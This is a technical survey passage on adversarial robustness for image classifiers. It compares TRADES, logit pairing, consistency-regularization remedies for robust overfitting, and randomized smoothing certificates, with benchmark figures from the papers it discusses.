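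In another earlier method, which adds a label loss on attacked copies, Zhang and colleagues first made the copies with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. The resulting network could not withstand PGD. Robust accuracy reached 45.89% after they switched to multi-step PGD. This is a reason to doubt that VAT with one pass would resist a strong attack.

Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the accuracy of the β = 6 network only to 56.43%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by a similar amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the accuracy of the TRADES network fell from 95.60% to 92.83%.

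The results of the individual attacks in AutoAttack help explain the three-point drop on CIFAR-10. PGD with an automatic step size, still using cross-entropy, left accuracy at 55.28%. PGD with a loss built from differences between logits, aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, left it at 53.10%, and FAB left it at 53.45%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four and left it at 59.43%. Gradient masking would normally make Square Attack stronger than the gradient-based attacks. The earlier figure was too high mainly because cross-entropy was not the best loss for the attack to use.

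TRADES also did well against attacks that its designers had not chosen. Zhang and colleagues used the method in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which tested each defence against programs from the five best attacking teams. These programs had access only to the defence's predicted labels. Their entry came first among about 2,000 submissions. The smallest change that fooled it was, on average, 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

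### Why TRADES held up better than logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing also penalises disagreement between clean and attacked copies of an input, but two released networks trained with it lost almost all their accuracy under stronger attacks. The table compares the two methods. Its step counts for logit pairing are those of the attacks in the original tests.

| | Adversarial logit pairing | TRADES |
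|---|---|---|
| What the search raises | The label loss, aimed at one chosen wrong class on ImageNet | Disagreement with the clean prediction, in any direction |
| Steps in the search | 40 on MNIST, up to 10 on ImageNet | 40 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10 |
| What the penalty compares | Logits, by squared distance | Confidence vectors, by cross-entropy or KL divergence |
| Images in the label loss | Clean and attacked, or clean only in a released network | Clean only |

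Neither the number of steps nor the label loss distinguishes the methods. TRADES computes the label loss without attacked images, as was done for one of the released ALP networks.

The difference in search loss may matter little when the network assigns nearly all probability to the correct class. In that case p(x) is almost identical to the label, so the disagreement −Σ pᵢ(x) ln pᵢ(x′) nearly equals the label loss on x′, and the two searches look for nearly the same perturbation. They differ when the clean prediction is uncertain or wrong.

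The best-supported explanation is the choice of attack target. On ImageNet, ALP trained against attacks aimed at one wrong class, while the TRADES search moves towards whichever class changes the prediction most. But the evidence is mixed, as Mosbach and colleagues found that dropping the target helped in one Tiny ImageNet setting and hurt in another.

The role of the distance measure is still a conjecture. Unlike the ALP penalty, a KL penalty mostly ignores differences between logits that leave the confidences unchanged. This difference could make the ALP loss surface harder for PGD to climb, but the published comparisons change several features at once. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a theorem supports their penalty but not the ALP penalty. The theorem explains why a low true maximum is desirable, but it does not guarantee that PGD finds that maximum.

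The difference in reputation also reflects the methods' main claims. For ALP, the claim was a large gain on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, while for TRADES it was on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

### Training runs in which TRADES masks its gradients

TRADES does not always avoid the problem. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks repeatedly on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and changed only the random seed. With β = 3, two of the runs gave these results:

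| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scored higher on clean images and under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half the other network's. Choosing between them by PGD score would therefore have selected the less robust network.

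They counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, with ten runs per setting, the counts were:

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 also helped, reducing the number of unstable runs from ten out of ten to zero with β = 3 and batches of 128. The original CIFAR-10 network used β = 6, where instability was rare, and AutoAttack found no sign of masking in it. The figures for small β in the trade-off table above are less certain because they come from PGD alone. CIFAR-10 is less prone to the problem than CIFAR-100, but if some of those networks masked their gradients, the true loss of robustness at low β is larger than the table shows.

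Li, Liang and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the training attack. The attack search pushes two outputs of the same network apart, while the weight update pushes them together, and the network may settle at weights where the search can no longer use gradients to separate them. In the unstable run they studied closely, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. The gradient of the KL term also jumped when the instability began, while that of the label loss stayed fairly steady. These observations fit their explanation but come largely from one seed. Some networks recovered without intervention. To help others recover, the researchers propose adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever the attack stops converging.

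### Pairing the two most opposed neighbours

TRADES always uses the clean image as one of the two copies. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) instead compares two perturbed copies. One is an ordinary adversarial example. The other is a "collaborative" example, a nearby image with unusually low label loss, found by using PGD to minimize the loss. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the average loss on clean test images was about 0.2, and small changes to the images could reduce it almost to zero.

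In an initial experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues penalised only the disagreement between the clean image and its collaborative copy. The network never trained on a harmful perturbation, but its accuracy under PGD was well above the near-zero accuracy of ordinary training, though clearly below that of TRADES. In a linear classifier, the most helpful direction is exactly opposite to the most harmful one, so reducing sensitivity to one also reduces sensitivity to the other. This can only partly explain the result, because on less robust networks the angle between the two perturbations was closer to 90 degrees.

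The full method starts with two slightly noisy copies of each image. At every step, it computes the label loss on the clean image and both copies. The image with the highest loss becomes the adversarial example, the one with the lowest becomes the collaborative example, and the method moves the two in directions that increase their disagreement. The training loss is the label loss on the clean image plus β times the final disagreement. Because the two examples can move in opposite directions, they can differ by up to twice the perturbation budget at each pixel.

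They consider three measures of disagreement: the squared distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and a symmetric KL divergence that averages both directions. All three treat the copies equally, which makes sense when neither is the reference. To see how each responds to the new pairing, suppose the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.3), the adversarial one (0.4, 0.6) and the collaborative one (0.95, 0.05).

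| Measure | Clean and adversarial | Collaborative and adversarial | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.18 | 0.61 | 3.4 times |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.046 | 0.195 | 4.2 times |
| Symmetric KL divergence | 0.188 | 0.921 | 4.9 times |

Symmetric KL reacts most strongly because the collaborative prediction is close to certainty. The new pairing can increase the largest squared distance at most fourfold, because if every allowed copy's prediction is within t of the clean one, no two copies' predictions can be more than 2t apart. Squeeze Training is thus a stricter version of the TRADES penalty rather than a different kind of constraint. Li, Guo and colleagues report a modest gain on CIFAR-10 of just over one point of robust accuracy over the best earlier methods without extra data.

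### Robustness from unlabelled images

Adding training data made a larger difference than adding terms to the loss. Robust classifiers appear to need many more training images than ordinary ones, and the disagreement term in TRADES can use unlabelled images. Two groups tested training with such images in 2019.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled images and guesses labels for the rest, and a second network then trains robustly on both sets. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains that the guesses are useful because the ordinary classifier is accurate on clean images, even though it is not robust.

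*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the loss for combining self-training with TRADES. For an unlabelled image u it is

ℓ(p(u), p_std(u)) + β · KL(p(u′), p_std(u))

where p_std is the ordinary classifier's prediction and u′ the attacked copy. The target therefore comes from a separate, fixed network. Unlike pure self-agreement, this loss gives the network no reward for a constant answer.

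Carmon and colleagues report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than five points above the previous best. On SVHN, adding the dataset's extra training images without their labels produced gains of 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain with labels. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.5% to 59.53% under AutoAttack, but this was still 6.5 points above TRADES without extra data. Their clean accuracy of 89.69% was also higher than that of TRADES.

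*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from a smaller set of labels. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. With additional images from a large uncurated collection, the method improved on the previous best by 4 points. Its reported accuracy of 56.30% fell only to 56.03% under AutoAttack.

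### TRADES and RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed the best known accuracy for each beside the AutoAttack figure. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but notes that it contains only robust models, and adds ordinary networks to show how much clean accuracy a defence loses. The most recent robust models are closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks than the early ones were, but the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

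Wang, Ye and colleagues still list TRADES among the "solid benchmarks" for adversarial training in 2026, but their experiments suggest that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and identified images so close to the boundary that a tenth of the usual budget was enough to fool the network. Weakening the training attack on those images had almost no effect on robust accuracy and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on all the other images made the network much less robust. TRADES applies the same β and budget to every image, so it cannot treat these two groups differently.

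## Two attacked copies of one image

TRADES compares a clean image with one attacked copy. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, compare two attacked copies instead. They alter an image in two random ways, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, attack each version separately, and penalise the difference between the two confidence vectors. The pair is symmetric, as in Siamese training, but an optimiser also adds a harmful perturbation to each copy. They introduced the penalty to correct robust overfitting, a fault of adversarial training.

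### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network that already fits every training image can usually train for much longer without losing accuracy on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does not hold for adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached its best robust accuracy on test images shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Its robust accuracy on test images then fell, even as it kept improving on attacked training images. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD.

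| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch (one pass through the training data). With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the PGD accuracy that the TRADES paper had reported on CIFAR-10. The TRADES figure came from an early epoch, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of its published lead under PGD therefore came from stopping training early. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none alone clearly beat early stopping.

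Hard training images seem to cause much of the decline. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, and followed the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on test images, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. They conclude that the network memorises the labels of the hard images. Removing hard images late in training improved robust test accuracy, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds another suspected cause, a loss that rises steeply when the weights change slightly.

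### The loss and the training loop

Let a₁ and a₂ be the two attacked copies of an image with label y. The loss that Tack and colleagues add to standard adversarial training gives

½ [ℓ(p(a₁), y) + ℓ(p(a₂), y)] + λ · JS(p̂(a₁), p̂(a₂))

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and p̂ is a sharpened confidence vector, softmax(z/τ). The temperature τ is 0.5 and the weight λ is 1 in most experiments. Each training step runs as follows:

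1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Draw two random augmentations for each image and apply them.
3. Attack each copy separately with ten steps of PGD that raise its label loss, within a budget of 8/255.
4. Average the label losses of the two attacked copies.
5. Divide both sets of logits by 0.5, apply the softmax and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
6. Add the two terms and update the weights.

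Dividing the logits by 0.5 squares every confidence and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the two copies give (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). This sharpening turns them into about (0.84, 0.16) and (0.69, 0.31), and the divergence triples, from 0.0055 to 0.0166. Tack and colleagues sharpen the vectors because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones.

The attacks in step 3 push each copy towards a wrong class, whereas the TRADES attack searches for disagreement. The penalty then trains the network to respond in the same way to both attacks. Tack and colleagues argue that the direction of an attack carries information about the image. If the network's second choice for a cat picture is "dog", an attack will probably turn the picture into a "dog", and this should also hold after a crop or a change of colour. In their tests, 77.45% of the successful attacks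 led to the wrong class that the network had ranked highest on the clean image.

### Best and final accuracy

The main experiments used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 200 epochs. Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, first without the new method and then with it. PGD took 100 steps.

| Data and base method | PGD, best epoch | PGD, final epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, final epoch |
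|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 52.67% → 57.39% | 44.86% → 56.38% | 47.63% → 49.05% | 40.43% → 48.57% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.85% → 54.98% | 50.83% → 54.89% | 49.32% → 49.01% | 46.32% → 47.68% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, wide ResNet | 55.65% → 60.99% | 49.80% → 58.41% | 51.24% → 54.08% | 45.62% → 52.36% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 29.65% → 32.24% | 22.25% → 30.62% | 25.38% → 25.52% | 19.85% → 24.55% |
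| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 20.87% → 23.24% | 11.60% → 21.24% | 16.03% → 16.90% | 9.63% → 15.69% |

The method nearly eliminates robust overfitting. In the first row, accuracy under AutoAttack falls seven points between the best and final epochs with adversarial training, but only half a point with the new method. Final clean accuracy is also higher in every row, rising from 84.57% to 86.45% on CIFAR-10. Across five random seeds, the new method's final accuracy under AutoAttack varied by less than 0.3 points and averaged 48.87%, compared with 40.71% for adversarial training.

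The gain is much smaller when compared with an early-stopped network. At the best epoch, it is 1.4 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. With TRADES on the smaller network, the method slightly lowers the best accuracy, although Tack and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. PGD also overestimates the benefit. On CIFAR-10, the best-epoch gain is 4.7 points under PGD, more than three times the gain under AutoAttack.

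Early stopping done properly requires holding some labelled images out of training to choose the best epoch. Tack and colleagues kept no such validation set, so they presumably picked the best epoch on the test images, which slightly inflates all the best-epoch figures. A method that needs no early stopping is more attractive when labels are scarce. Their network, trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, reached 41.2% accuracy under PGD.

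### Augmentation against agreement

The comparison above changes two things at once. The baselines used only random crops and horizontal flips, while the new method used AutoAugment, a more varied set of alterations that was developed for ordinary training and includes Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. Tack and colleagues also measured the two changes separately on CIFAR-10, using standard adversarial training and PGD at the final epoch.

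| Augmentation and penalty | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 44.86% |
| Crops, flips and Cutout | 49.95% |
| AutoAugment | 55.18% |
| AutoAugment, agreement between two unattacked copies | 53.11% |
| AutoAugment, agreement between one attacked and one unattacked copy | 53.20% |
| AutoAugment, agreement between two attacked copies | 56.38% |

Augmentation accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points gained, and the agreement penalty for 1.2. Without sharpening (temperature τ = 1), robust accuracy was 55.79%, so about half of the penalty's contribution depends on sharpening.

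In the last three rows, penalizing disagreement between randomly altered copies made the network less robust than using no penalty, even though the label loss still included attacked images. It also raised clean accuracy to 88.01%. The penalty improved robustness only when both copies had been attacked. The robustness figures all come from PGD, and differences of one or two points might change under AutoAttack.

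With TRADES, augmentation was less useful. Replacing crops and flips with AutoAugment lowered final accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.32% to 46.03%, and adding the agreement penalty raised it to 47.68%. Using crops and flips for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment for the rest helped more, giving 48.50% without the penalty. *TASER* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different smoothness penalty on TRADES. Flips and crops raised the baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.0% to 34.4%, and the penalty helped less as the augmentation became stronger.

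The choice of distance can also reduce robustness. When Tack and colleagues used the KL divergence in the combination with TRADES, accuracy under PGD rose to 53.58%, from 50.83% for TRADES with crops and flips, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.32% to 43.25%. The network's average confidence on clean images was unusually low, at 0.37, and they suspect that this made it vulnerable to AutoAttack.

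### Larger budgets and other norms

Tack and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with budgets and norms they had not used in training. An ℓ₁ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. The table gives final accuracy under 100-step PGD. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an earlier remedy for robust overfitting, perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

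| Attack | Adversarial training | With AWP | With attacked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 65.93% | not reported | 73.74% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 19.23% | not reported | 23.47% |
| ℓ₂, 150/255 | 52.56% | 61.39% | 65.81% |
| ℓ₂, 300/255 | 25.68% | 36.05% | 36.87% |
| ℓ₁, 2000/255 | 45.96% | 56.30% | 58.66% |
| ℓ₁, 4000/255 | 36.85% | 48.37% | 50.79% |

The gains under the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms are large, but the baseline in the second column had already overfitted. AWP achieves at least two-thirds of each gain without a second copy of the image, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from avoiding overfitting. At the budget used in training, AWP was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack (49.60% against 48.57%), although its clean accuracy was six points lower.

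### Agreement with an averaged teacher

Zhang, Gao and colleagues brought the Mean Teacher method from semi-supervised learning into adversarial training. The current network, called the student, processes the attacked image x′, and the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, processes the clean image x. The attack looks for the x′ that maximises

ℓ(p_student(x′), y) + λ · ‖p_student(x′) − p_teacher(x)‖²

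and training then lowers the same quantity by changing the student's weights. Unlike the attack on each copy in the two-copy method, this one raises the disagreement as well as the label loss. After each update, every teacher weight becomes 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's. The average therefore reaches back about a thousand updates, or roughly two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10. The penalty starts only when the learning rate first drops, because the predictions are too inaccurate before then. The teacher is the network that people use after training.

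With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.96% to 50.75%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images at the final epoch shrank from 42 points to 17. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and by 4.3 on SVHN. Adding the method to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised it by 1.6 points, to 51.16%.

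Zhang, Gao and colleagues argue that most earlier remedies for robust overfitting are also forms of consistency training, even where their designers did not present them that way. The remedies differ mainly in where the target comes from, but also in how they measure distance from it. The target can be the network's own prediction on another copy of the image, an average of its predictions from earlier epochs, or the output of a separately trained network.

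This describes the losses fairly, but it does not establish that agreement prevents overfitting. A target taken from a network's predictions is also softer than a label that puts all the probability on one class, so it may simply discourage the network from memorising hard images. Lee and colleagues pursue that aim without a second copy. They soften each image's label in proportion to its difficulty and report that this improves robustness.

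In an ablation, Zhang, Gao and colleagues kept the consistency loss but removed the weight average, and the gap between training and test accuracy stayed almost the same. The average mainly raised robust accuracy soon after the learning rate dropped, and the student without it eventually performed about as well. The consistency loss therefore accounted for most of the reduction in overfitting, though the experiment does not separate the effect of agreement from that of softer targets.

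### Robust Alignment changes the target

The methods above push the predictions for different versions of an image towards each other. Wang, Ye and colleagues object that a network can keep the correct label without treating every perturbed version alike. In their view its response should change along with the input, provided the predicted class stays the same. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), also starts with two augmented copies x₁ and x₂ and their attacked versions a₁ and a₂, but blends each pair with a random weight β between 0 and 1. The penalty is

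JS(p(βa₁ + (1 − β)a₂), βp(x₁) + (1 − β)p(x₂))

The network's prediction for the blended attacked images should thus match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones. If the clean predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the target for an equal blend is (0.8, 0.2). The penalty does not require the two copies to agree with each other. If β is close to 1, the second copy hardly matters, and the penalty resembles the one in TRADES. RAAT applies the penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly, and weakens the attack on images very close to the decision boundary.

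A theorem links the penalty to the network's derivatives, but it includes only the second and higher derivatives, so a linear function would incur no penalty, however steep it was. This is because the theorem lets the attack budget shrink to zero. With a nonzero budget, the penalty also includes the change that the attack causes in the output. The theorem leaves out this change, which matters most for robustness, so the support for RAAT is mainly experimental.

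### The gain over early-stopped training

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results at the best epoch, which is the fairest point of comparison with early stopping. Each cell gives the accuracy of adversarial training alone, then with the addition. "Attacked pairs" is the method of Tack and colleagues, which both later groups reran.

| Results from | Network | Addition | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
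|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tack and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Attacked pairs, AutoAugment | 83.43% → 85.25% | 47.63% → 49.05% |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Attacked pairs | 83.62% → 84.73% | 46.96% → 49.16% |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Mean Teacher | 83.62% → 83.56% | 46.96% → 50.75% |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | Wide ResNet | Mean Teacher | 86.84% → 84.52% | 51.56% → 53.46% |
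| Wang, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Attacked pairs | 82.92% → 83.42% | 46.74% → 47.72% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 | RAAT | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Wide ResNet | Attacked pairs | 87.49% → 86.90% | 50.96% → 50.83% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Wide ResNet | RAAT | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |

Attacked pairs add one or two points on the smaller network. On the wide ResNet, they add almost three points in the original experiments, which included AutoAugment, but nothing in the 2026 rerun, which used only crops and flips. RAAT beats attacked pairs by 0.2 points on the smaller network, which is about the variation between runs, and by a more convincing 0.9 points on the wide network. Mean Teacher has the largest gain on the smaller network, but the 2026 tables omit it, so it cannot be compared directly with RAAT.

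Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger recent defence that already averages the network's weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.60% to 28.08% on CIFAR-100, with slightly higher clean accuracy on both. In the same comparison, adversarial training with weight averaging alone reached 49.89% on CIFAR-10. Tack and colleagues obtained a lower 49.05% from attacked pairs with the same network design, though the two figures come from different experiments.

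Attacking two copies doubles the computation, to about 22 gradient computations per image. Tack and colleagues found that halving the number of epochs barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 48.57% after 200 epochs and 48.50% after 100, so the method can match the total computation of ordinary adversarial training. RAAT needs a further weak attack to find the images near the boundary. Mean Teacher attacks only one copy and adds little more than a pass through the teacher, so it needs the least computation per epoch of the three.

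## Randomised smoothing

Training on small random noise does little to protect a network from an attacker unless noise is also added at prediction time. Randomised smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of each input, runs the network on all of them and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation below a certain length can change the winning class. That length grows as the network's predictions become steadier under noise, which a consistency loss on noisy copies encourages.

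### The certified radius

Let f be any classifier, here called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + δ) = c), where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Suppose f gives the leading class on a share p_A of all noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Then g returns the same class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

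R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The least favourable case is p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The table shows this radius for σ = 0.5.

| Share of noisy copies in the leading class | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The vote has the same winner in every row, so the differences don't affect clean accuracy. But moving from 0.90 to 0.99 changes only nine votes in a hundred and makes the radius 80% larger. Steadier predictions are therefore worth having even on images that the vote already classifies correctly. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

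Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance from an image to the nearest error is the same expression, with an error rate of μ = 1 − p_A. The formula holds for a network without smoothing only if the decision boundary is flat, but it is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier's vote whatever the shape of the boundary.

### Why the bound holds for any network

Think of the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the image. With two classes, the argument runs as follows:

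1. Suppose f errs on 10% of the cloud around x.
2. The attacker adds δ to the image, which moves the whole cloud by δ. Points far out in the direction of δ become more likely, and points on the opposite side become less likely.
3. The attack gains most if all the errors lie as far as possible in the direction of δ. Cohen and colleagues show this with an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests. The errors then fill everything beyond a plane at right angles to δ, so the worst possible base classifier is a linear one.
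4. For that classifier, the share of correct votes falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, an attack of length 0.5 can lower class A's share of the vote to 0.61 at worst, so A still wins. An attack of length 0.64 can lower the share to one half.

The proof assumes nothing about how f works or was trained. It does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate a certified radius as it inflated the PGD results for logit pairing. The bound is also tight because a linear classifier reaches it, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate shows.

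### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

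Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit is only 0.99993, so this procedure cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ. For the linear classifier with 3,072 pixels, an image with a score of 1 lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, but with σ = 8/255 the certified radius would be at most 0.12. Useful certificates need heavy noise, and the experiments below use σ from 0.25 to 1.0, about 8 to 32 times 8/255.

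The usual measure is certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack is an upper bound.

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images with an ordinary classification loss. With the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3.

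### Stability training with noise at test time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, had already proved a weaker bound. They used the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence, to measure how far apart the two noise distributions are. For σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.90 and 0.10, their formula gives a radius of 0.52, compared with 0.64 from the later theorem. But they were the ones who connected certificates to consistency training, by training the base classifier with stability training and keeping the noise at test time.

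They write, "We do not claim stability training alone yields adversarial robustness." When they set the test-time noise to zero, the model was vulnerable to attack. They contrast their method with adversarial logit pairing, which relies on the penalty alone.

On MNIST, their method had a certified accuracy of 69.0% at radius 1.58 and a clean accuracy of 98.9%. The best earlier provable defence in their comparison, a chain of several networks, certified more images (74.6%) but had a clean accuracy of 81.4%. On CIFAR-10 they report 65.6% at radius 36, compared with 58.7% for the earlier defence. This radius is presumably in brightness levels, which would make it 0.14 on the scale used here.

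Li, Wang and colleagues also attacked their classifier, averaging each gradient over many noise draws so that the randomness would not mask it. The classifier did slightly worse than TRADES against small perturbations and better against large ones. Its accuracy under attack was clearly higher than its certified accuracy, which could mean that the bound was loose or that stronger attacks exist. The tighter 2019 theorem shows that the loose bound explains at least part of the gap.

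They also report that stability training works better than plain training on noisy images, but a later comparison did not confirm this on CIFAR-10. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, measured the average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. With σ = 0.5, the average was 0.521 for stability training and 0.525 for plain training on noisy images. On MNIST, stability training was slightly ahead, at 1.572 against 1.558. The two groups used different networks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

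Jeong and Shin's explanation is that stability training optimises the network for both clean and noisy images. That suited Zheng and colleagues, whose network had to handle undistorted images. A smoothed classifier passes only noisy images to its base network, so part of the training goes to inputs the base network never receives.

### Two noisy copies and their average

Jeong and Shin therefore drop the clean copy. Their loss uses two noisy copies of each image, x + δ₁ and x + δ₂, with confidence vectors p₁ and p₂ and average p̄ = ½(p₁ + p₂):

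½ [ℓ(p₁, y) + ℓ(p₂, y)] + λ · ½ [KL(p̄, p₁) + KL(p̄, p₂)] + η · H(p̄)

The first part is the label loss from ordinary noise training. The second penalises the divergence of each prediction from the average prediction. It resembles the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but with the arguments of each KL term swapped. In the last part, H is the entropy −Σ p̄ᵢ ln p̄ᵢ, which is largest when the average prediction spreads probability evenly across the classes.

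For the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the average is (0.8, 0.2), the KL part is 0.035 and the entropy is 0.50. With typical weights of λ = 10 and η = 0.5, these add 0.35 and 0.25 to the loss. If the first class is correct, the label loss adds 0.23. The agreement penalty is a major part of the loss here, but it was negligible in the linear example with small noise.

The argument for the penalty follows TRADES in splitting the robust error into images that the vote gets wrong and images that it gets right but with too small a radius. If the network's output is the same for every noisy copy of an image, one class gets all the votes and the second kind of error disappears. The certificate does not require perfect agreement, but training can work towards it with ordinary gradients, which a vote count does not provide.

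Two alternative methods replace the votes, which provide no useful gradient, with average confidences. SmoothAdv, from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. It uses PGD to search for the perturbation that most reduces the average confidence in the correct class over several noisy copies of the image, then trains the network on noisy versions of the perturbed image. *MACER* (2020) directly maximises an approximate certified radius without running an attack.

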